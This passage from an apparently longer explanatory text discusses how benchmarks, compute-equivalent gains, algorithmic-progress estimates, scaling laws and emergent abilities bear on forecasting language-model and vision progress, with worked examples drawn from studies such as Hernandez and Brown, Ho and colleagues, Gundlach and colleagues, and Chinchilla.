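The two datasets differ in size by only a factor of two, but the cache helped almost three times as much on the Wikipedia articles. Apart from the marker for unknown words, the largest gains were on names such as "Meridian", "Churchill" and "Blythe". Penn Treebank has only 10,000 different words and replaces many such names with the unknown-word marker, so remembering names helps a model less on that test.

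A year before a transformer set the record on WikiText-103, Merity and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2017 were bad at remembering recently seen words. This weakness was visible on Wikipedia text but much harder to see on Penn Treebank, so a forecaster who tracked only that older benchmark had little reason to expect much improvement from a network with better access to distant words.

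### A gain that a benchmark missed

GPT-2's results show how misleading a benchmark can be as a measure of a model's general ability. In February 2019, GPT-2 set records on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 without training on either. On One Billion Word, its perplexity was 42.2, worse than the 30.0 of a single LSTM from 2016. The 2013–2016 trend on that benchmark reached 42.2 in autumn 2014, more than four years before GPT-2 appeared.

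GPT-2 scored worse because its training data was less like the test, not because it was a worse model of English than a 2014 network. The LSTM had trained on hundreds of millions of words from the same news source as the test, so it had learned the typical subjects, phrasing and formatting. GPT-2 had trained on general web pages and not on this style. The benchmark's sentences were also shuffled, which removed the long context that helped GPT-2 on other tests. OpenAI tested the model without further training, and fine-tuning it on the benchmark's own text would presumably have improved its score a lot.

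Perplexity on One Billion Word's shuffled news sentences also does not measure GPT-2's ability to attempt tasks it had not been trained for. In early 2019, the same model scored worse than the previous best on One Billion Word, slightly better than Transformer-XL on WikiText-103 (17.5, down from 18.3), and much better than the previous best on Penn Treebank.

The date of a record also depends on who trains the largest model. OpenAI released results for four sizes of GPT-2, and their perplexities on WikiText-103 cover almost the whole range of records from late 2016 to early 2019:

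| Weights | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|
| 124 million | 37.5 |
| 355 million | 26.4 |
| 774 million | 22.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.5 |

The smallest version of GPT-2 roughly matches the convolutional network that held the record in December 2016, and the largest beats every earlier system in the table. All four versions have the same basic architecture and learned from the same web pages. If OpenAI had trained only the smallest, GPT-2's result on this benchmark would have looked two years old.

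## How much of the gain came from architecture, computing power and data

Researchers separate the effect of a new architecture from that of a larger model by comparing how much training compute each method needs to reach the same score.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which an older method's training compute must grow to match the new method's performance. If the older method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the newer one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. This number means the same thing on every benchmark, unlike a difference in BLEU or perplexity, and it lets us compare a better design directly with more training compute.

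The gain can depend on scale. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, the *irreducible loss*. The part above the floor, the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute C:

old method: reducible loss = a₁ × C^(−b₁)

new method: reducible loss = a₂ × C^(−b₂)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute with which the new method matches an old one trained with C. Dividing C by that amount gives the gain:

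gain = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) × C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute, C. If b₂ is larger, the gain grows with C.

If b₁ is 0.06, b₂ is 0.08, and both methods have a reducible loss of 8 at 10¹² FLOP, the gain grows as C^0.25.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | New method's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.60 | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
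| 10²⁰ | 2.65 | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.52 | 10²¹ | 1,000 |

These methods would perform equally at 10¹² FLOP, and the old one would be better below that. The gain also depends on which method's compute C refers to. In the last row, C is the old method's compute, 10²⁴ FLOP. If the new method has 10²⁴ FLOP instead, the old one needs 10²⁸ to match it, a gain of 10,000. Measured this way, the gain grows as C^(b₂/b₁ − 1), which here is C^0.33.

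The gain can't be expressed as an amount of compute when the older method's error levels off above the target, because no amount of compute would let that method reach it.

### Cheaper ways to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared 16 convolutional networks by the compute each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. They trained most of the networks with public code and few adjustments, and counted the compute used until each network matched their own copy of AlexNet, which had a top-5 error of 20.9%. The table lists AlexNet and the networks that set an efficiency record.

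| Network | Passes through the training images | Compute per pass, relative to AlexNet | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 0.74 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 24 | 0.18 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.18 | 25 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 4 | 0.5 | 44 |

By 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient.

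Every network in the table is convolutional, so the 44-fold gain came from improvements within one architecture. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, residual connections, automated search for good designs and a better choice of network size. They also credit batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs during training. They did not measure how much each improvement contributed.

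The figure depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Changing the step size more smoothly during training often made the newer networks two to four times more efficient by this measure, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy. Even a more accurate network can need more compute to reach AlexNet's error of 20.9%. VGG-11, a deeper network from 2014, needed 38% more, though its final error was 13.2%.

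None of this measures the jump in 2012, because AlexNet is the starting point. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed to reach its level of accuracy, but did not try to estimate by how much. The size of that reduction may well be undefined, because extra compute could not have improved the hand-designed features of the older systems.

### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

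In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) analysed published ImageNet results instead of retraining networks. Starting from a collection of 124 models, they fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The year stands for the quality of the algorithms, so a network from 2018 counts as using its compute better than one from 2014, whatever its design.

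Dividing the credit for a gain is difficult because the factors interact. Suppose better algorithms and more compute together raise accuracy by 20 points. If the algorithms change first, they add 8 points and compute adds the other 12. If compute changes first, it adds 6 and the algorithms add 14. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each factor's contribution over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the *Shapley value*. In this example, algorithms get (8 + 14)/2 = 11 points and compute gets (12 + 6)/2 = 9.

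The table shows some of their results. BiT-L is the large convolutional network that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained in 2019, and ViT-H/14 is the largest of the first vision transformers.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
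| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same 1.3 million images. Later gains depended more on compute and larger image datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu judge that algorithms and compute were about equally important across the whole period.

The share for algorithms is an upper limit on the share for architecture, since it also includes training methods and any other improvement over time. Liu and colleagues found that newer training methods alone accounted for almost half of the accuracy a ResNet-50 could gain. In the table, the vision transformer ViT-H/14 has a slightly larger share for algorithms than BiT-L, but this difference cannot isolate the effect of attention because the formula has no term for it.

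Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown estimated a longer halving time, 16 months, partly because they measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, whose accuracy is easy to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and less than one month for 88%. Near the limit of what older methods can do, even a small improvement in algorithms saves a great deal of compute.

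Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy retrained the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989. Newer training methods cut its error by more than half without extra data or compute. A miniature vision transformer with the same compute did poorly, so attention would have been little use in 1989, even to someone who knew how to build it.

### Published language models from 2012 to 2023

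In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took a similar approach to text. They gathered 231 models with a known perplexity on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, along with each model's publication date, number of weights and amount of training text. They used at most three models per paper in the main analysis to keep a few papers from dominating it.

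Their formula has one term for the size of the model and one for the amount of text:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is time in years. The first term shrinks as models grow, and the second shrinks as the training text grows. Both terms also shrink over time at constant rates, p and q, which represent algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others.

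Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Developers increased the compute they used by a factor of about a million over the same years, so added compute contributed somewhat more than better algorithms did. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues observed no gain even half that large in their data.

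The fit estimates the effect of the transformer as a constant factor separating the 103 transformers in the data from the 127 other models. Transformers had a reducible loss about 4.6% lower (3.0% to 7.0%), equivalent to using 7.2 times more compute (3.3 to 45.7). A factor of 7.2 is almost three doublings, so in this fit each doubling of compute lowers the loss by only about 1.6%. The compute interval is so wide because a small error in the loss therefore becomes a large error in compute.

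A 7.2-fold gain equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. That is a lot for one change, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, but most of the progress had other causes.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether algorithmic progress sped up. They estimated separate halving times for the periods before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, the halving time was much shorter in the later period. With the other cutoffs, progress was usually only slightly faster in the later period. This is weak evidence that the transformer, which appeared in June 2017, sped up progress, because the data before 2017 are sparse and a lasting change of pace should have shown up almost as well with a cutoff at the start of 2018. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test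 could have missed a modest one.

They also used Shapley values to divide the credit. The 2018 transformer in the table is the one Baevski and Auli used to set the WikiText-103 record.

| From | To | Larger model | More text | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

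The second row is weak evidence that the sharp fall in perplexity in 2018 came mostly from a larger network, because the formula behind this table has no separate term for transformers and assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. The formula therefore includes only two years of average algorithmic progress between the two models, and could not attribute a sudden gain to the new architecture.

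The formula Anson Ho uses to estimate the overall trend also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, he calls this assumption clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for it could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating. Ho still thinks efficiency has probably improved severalfold each year, because multiple methods support that conclusion, but he does not trust any particular number.

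### LSTMs and transformers trained side by side

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by training both architectures on the same text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) with small models, transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models used the same tokens and the same collection of web pages, and the team tuned the step size for each architecture. The figures here come from the revised version of the paper.

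The gap widened as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80).

Gundlach and colleagues set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so ten times more compute lowers the reducible loss by about 14% and 19% respectively. Putting these into the formula for the gain gives an exponent of 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, which means the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In terms of the transformer's compute, the exponent is 0.39 and the gain grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase.

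They then extended the curves to the compute of well-known models in later years:

| Comparison | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Measured at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Measured at a loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Extrapolated to 2017 compute | about 77 |
| Extrapolated to 2023 compute (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 |

The 352-fold gain is calculated as if developers still divided compute between model size and training text as they did in 2020. A better division, which researchers published in 2022, multiplies the gain by another 3.7.

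Later refinements to the transformer did much less. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" version with older forms of four components, including the position signals and the nonlinearity. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, and the two had almost the same scaling exponent. Tests of one component at a time had suggested a 3.55-fold gain. Such tests probably exaggerate a component's importance, because the rest of the design suits the version being replaced.

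They estimate a total 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of this and the better division of compute for 16%. They therefore call algorithmic progress "punctuated", meaning that rare changes of architecture interrupt long periods of small refinements. There was much less progress at small scales. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that the total gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years.

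This account can also explain why Ho and colleagues found fairly steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author disclaims expertise, gives a simple example in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, a method that tracks efficiency over time records a further tenfold improvement, or about 39% a year, even though nobody has improved an algorithm since 2018. This improvement appears only when the baseline is an LSTM rather than the 2018 transformer.

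### How far to trust the extrapolation

The measured gaps of 7.9 and 29 are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models. The figure of 352 is much less certain because it is extrapolated from models that used around 10¹⁷ FLOP or less, and the curves would have to hold for about another five orders of magnitude of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they pinned the curve to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in 2023, originally 3,360-fold, ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the curve's other constant fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the losses in the range they measured. In nearly all of these cases, most of the gain still came from changes that matter more at larger scales. The conclusion that progress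 was uneven is therefore more reliable than any of the large multipliers.

The choice of LSTM may also matter, because it had one layer while the largest transformer had 16. Gundlach and colleagues did try two layers, which were worse at every size they tested, but the best LSTMs for translation had eight, and depth might help more in larger models. The small size of the models also distorts the comparison. The largest LSTM has 20.5 million weights, but 19.3 million of them are in its token table, which stores 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. Only about 1.2 million are in the recurrent layer. In a large LSTM, the recurrent layers would hold a much larger share of the weights, so its loss may fall at a different rate.

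Other estimates of the transformer's gain differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues describe their 77-fold estimate as slightly higher than earlier ones, and attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold. Their paper also quotes a 61-fold gain from Hernandez and Brown, which is for English-to-French translation.

Hernandez and Brown calculated it from published training costs. The LSTM translator that Sutskever and colleagues built in 2014 took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The base transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and reached the same quality about 20% of the way through its training:

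4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

The same calculation gives only a 9-fold gain for Google's 2016 recurrent translator, which already had the attention and residual connections that the 2014 system lacked. Much of the 61-fold gain therefore seems to come from improvements to recurrent networks before the transformer appeared. The comparison is rough because the two figures refer to different levels of quality and rest on estimates of the computation used.

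The gains of 9 for translation and 7.2 for text prediction are close to each other and far below 77, but neither rules out the higher figure. Google's network was a much stronger baseline than a one-layer LSTM without attention, and Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. The evidence doesn't narrow the gain at the scale of 2017 much beyond a range of 5 to 100.

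### Better training text

Better data can also reduce the compute a model needs, and the methods above mostly cannot separate this effect from that of better algorithms. An experiment from September 2026 varied data and algorithms independently. It used seven transformer recipes (the details of the network and how it is trained), one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public collections of web text from the same years. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

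Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the models were scored on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times more compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times more. These gains overlap. Multiplied together they would give a 44-fold improvement, but changing both gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57 times a year.

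The result is compatible with a large gain from replacing LSTMs, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, already used a transformer, so the switch came before the period measured. The modest 3.7-fold gain from six years of refinements agrees fairly well with the small effects that Gundlach and colleagues found for changes made after 2017. Better text cannot explain the gap between their LSTMs and transformers, because they trained both on the same text.

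The choice of training data may matter less in the largest models. Careful filtering helps a small network a lot because it has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering may leave too little. Results also depend on the test questions. Models trained on one collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than those trained on the older web text, probably because the questions were mostly about ordinary English prose.

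### Architecture and the growth of compute

Dividing the credit between architecture and compute assumes that developers could have used the same amount of compute to train the older design, which is doubtful for recurrent networks. The compute-equivalent gain is based on the number of operations and doesn't include the time they take. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and it would have to process every training passage one token at a time.

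Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of 7.2 may understate the transformer's importance, because if an architecture makes it practical to use thousands of chips at once, some of the progress their method attributes to compute also depends on the architecture. The same holds for AlexNet, whose developers could use two GPUs effectively because convolution consists of many identical calculations.

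## What small experiments can predict about larger models

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, its training data or its training compute. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to estimate the result of a larger one. These estimates are fairly accurate for the loss of an existing architecture, but less accurate for its scores on particular tasks. The formula does not predict architectures that nobody has built yet.

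### Fitting and extending a curve

Suppose a network reaches losses of 3.80, 3.40 and 3.08 when trained with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and the irreducible loss is 1.80.

1. Subtracting the irreducible loss leaves 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28.
2. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this remainder by 0.8. The remainder is therefore proportional to C^(−0.097), because 10^(−0.097) is 0.8. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the three points lie on a straight line.
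3. Reaching 10²³ FLOP takes three more tenfold steps, so the remainder should be 1.28 × 0.8³ = 0.66 and the loss 2.46.

The irreducible loss is the weak point because nobody can observe it directly. If it is 1.50 instead, the remainders are 2.30, 1.90 and 1.58, and a straight line still passes within 0.01 of every point. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting values, so these three runs are not enough to distinguish the two values. Changing the irreducible loss to 1.50 lowers the forecast for 10²³ FLOP only from 2.46 to 2.40, but it lowers the forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP from 2.14 to 2.01, which is a large difference so close to the minimum loss.

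### Curves for recurrent and convolutional networks

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changes with the amount of training data, before transformers were in wide use. They cut each training set into subsets, starting at about 0.1% of the data or less and roughly doubling in size. For each subset, they searched for the best model size and measured the error on the same held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In every task, the error fell as a power of the amount of training data.

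| Task and measure | Networks | Exponent | Fall when training data double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words, loss | LSTMs and other recurrent networks | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting characters, loss | Recurrent | 0.094 | 6% |
| German to English, wrong tokens | LSTM with attention | 0.128 | 8% |
| Speech, wrong characters | Two LSTM-based systems | 0.299 | 19% |
| ImageNet, top-1 error | ResNets | 0.309 | 19% |
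| ImageNet, top-5 error | ResNets | 0.488 | 29% |

The power law held only over part of the range. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ResNets did no better than guessing. A network of fixed size also stopped improving once it had more data than it could use. One speech network with 1.7 million weights levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

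Hestness and colleagues also found that a better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. The exponent was almost the same for LSTMs with two and four layers and for a recurrent network with a rather different structure. They suggested that researchers could therefore compare designs on small datasets and expect similar relative gains on larger ones. They warned, though, that a badly tuned network may still do no better than guessing on a dataset large enough for a well-tuned one to learn from.

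This advice would have been very useful in 2017 if it had held for all architectures, but all the language models in the study were recurrent, so it was weak evidence about other kinds of language model. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found the same in speech, and other work that found little difference between architectures.

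### Transformer curves and the Chinchilla correction

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended this approach from data to model size. Kaplan and colleagues then applied it to transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting the token tables. With enough text and training, the loss depended on the number of weights, N:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

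For a network with 1.5 billion weights, the predicted loss is 2.30, and each doubling of the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered very little. A wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of the same length. LSTMs with as many weights as a transformer predicted the early tokens of a passage equally well, but predicted the later ones less well. A trial on short sentences could therefore have missed most of the difference between the two.

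The formula predicts that loss will keep falling toward zero as models grow, so it must fail at some size. Kaplan and colleagues found that their laws for compute and for data would contradict each other at about 10¹² weights and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though they said these figures could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

A more practical error, which appeared sooner, was their implied advice that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Developers also trained several later models on about 300 billion tokens, even though the models differed greatly in size.

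Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times more compute. They gave two main reasons for the disagreement:

- Kaplan and colleagues lowered the step size on the same schedule in every run. This made the loss of a short run look worse than it would have been with a schedule of the right length.
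- Many of their models had fewer than 100 million weights, and the curves bend slightly, so very small models point in a different direction from larger ones.

The two recommendations differ only moderately at small scales. For 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a best size of 4.7 billion weights and Hoffmann and colleagues' gives 2.9 billion, a difference of a factor of 1.6. For the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind used for its Gopher model, the formulas give about 485 billion and 69 billion, a difference of a factor of seven. The gap widens because the error in the exponent has a larger effect as the amount of computation grows.

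Hoffmann and colleagues tested their forecast by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had used about the same compute to train 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a large, mixed text collection. It also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. These results are good evidence for the correction, although Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm.

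Their formula for the loss has a floor and separate terms for weights and tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of points in a published chart and refitted it:

loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

D is the number of training tokens. The table shows the results for three small models and the two large ones, calculated with the unrounded constants.

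| Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Weights term | Tokens term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

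Gopher's extra weights lower its loss by 0.03 compared with Chinchilla, but the shortage of text raises it by 0.06.

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula because the original constants did not match the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants predict a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, while the corrected ones predict 1.97. By the corrected formula, lowering the loss by another 0.05 would take about ten times more compute. The original constants also imply about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. So even with hundreds of runs and a suitable formula, a fitting mistake could have misdirected a very expensive project.

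### What the curves could have shown in 2012 and 2017

A scaling law describes only the architecture used in the experiments it was fitted to. In 2012, a curve fitted to Fisher-vector systems could have predicted how much those systems would gain from more photographs, but it would have contained no information about AlexNet.

A small trial of a convolutional network could have been discouraging. The ResNets that Hestness and colleagues trained still performed at about chance level with 25 images per category, about as many as researchers used on Caltech 101. The comparison is loose, because Caltech 101 had a tenth as many categories and the ResNets ran without some of the usual protection against overfitting. With hundreds of images per category, the steep fall in error would have been obvious. But someone first had to build a large convolutional network and get it to train on ImageNet,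 which was most of the work behind the 2012 result.

A researcher in 2017 was better placed, and could use the LSTM curve in the table above to predict that ten times more text would lower the loss by 14%. This was a sensible forecast for LSTMs, and it could help the researcher notice when another design did better than more data alone could explain. It gave no reason to expect that such a design would arrive that year.

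Once the transformer existed, a small trial could compare it with an LSTM, but the result depended on the trial's scale. Suppose an old design has a reducible loss of 2.00 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and a new one has 2.10. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old design's reducible loss by 14% and the new one's by 19%, about the rates that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and transformers. The new design is 5% worse at 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly better at 10¹⁸, and 27% better at 10²³. A researcher who ran only the first trial would probably drop the new design, but trials at three or four sizes would show the gap closing, which is the best argument for comparing curves rather than single scores.

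Small models are also harder to compare fairly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models of up to 268 million. The result depended on how many combinations of settings, such as the step size, they tried at each model size. With four combinations no law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate, but it was clear with 64 and accurate with 256.

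Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations therefore has a 73% chance of finding a good one for the larger model but only a 28% chance for the smaller one, and would need 16 tries to raise that to 73%. A new architecture can lose a lightly tuned trial just because researchers are less familiar with the settings that suit it.

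Lourie and colleagues used only small, thoroughly tuned models to answer an old design question: whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before or after each attention or feed-forward step. The original transformer did so after, and many later versions do so before. Their trials showed that rescaling before the step works better as models grow. They are more cautious about using such small models to forecast an exact loss at large scale, because small errors compound. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so cost isn't a serious obstacle.

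### Abilities that appear suddenly

Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. They collected dozens of apparent examples. As compute increases, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range and then rises sharply. The table lists some of the points at which this happened.

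| Ability | First model to show it | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better at word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
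| Word in Context | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds are imprecise because each model family has only a few sizes. PaLM, for instance, had no version between 62 and 540 billion weights. The thresholds also vary between families. The ability to do three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion weights in GPT-3's family and 68 billion in LaMDA's.

When models fail a task until they reach a certain scale, people can mistake the failure for a limit of the architecture. This happened with Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause might be its architecture or its training task, both of which used only the text to the left, and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with the same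 left-to-right approach and about eight times more compute, so GPT-3's failure was at least partly a matter of scale.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. *Emergence* (2025) quotes them as saying that a score that rises unevenly as a model improves makes an ability seem to appear suddenly, while a smoother score for the same outputs shows steady, predictable gains.

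An exact-match score counts an answer only if every token is correct. If a model gives each correct token a probability of p, it gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ, a relationship that *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces to the curve xⁿ. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on the answer's tokens.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Each token correct | Whole answer, 5 tokens | Whole answer, 10 tokens | Whole answer, 20 tokens |
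|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 71% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 92% | 65% | 42% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 96% | 81% | 65% | 42% |

The loss improves at the same rate from each row to the next, but the ability to give 20-token answers seems to appear only in the last two rows. Small tests can also miss improvement. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but a test with many thousands of questions would show that it was improving.

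Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. They found that on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because the same sudden rises occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice and pⁿ cannot create a jump. They also could not predict from the smooth loss at what size the score would start to rise.

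*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated models on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures: the probability a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, the squared error of its probabilities. Performance on all three measures started to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the resulting definition, which calls an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

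That is a serious objection to the idea that scoring explains everything. It also makes the problem easier, because a scaling law can estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss. But researchers still have to observe the threshold once, in a model that has already passed it.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in a small transformer on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This is weaker evidence about abilities, because a model can start writing different kinds of words without gaining a new skill.

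The scoring argument accounts well for exact-match tasks such as arithmetic, but less well for tests like MMLU. It is also little help to a forecaster who doesn't have the smoother score in advance. For example, a company that wants to know when a model will give correct 20-token answers can make little use of the fact that the underlying probability is rising unless it has measured that probability.

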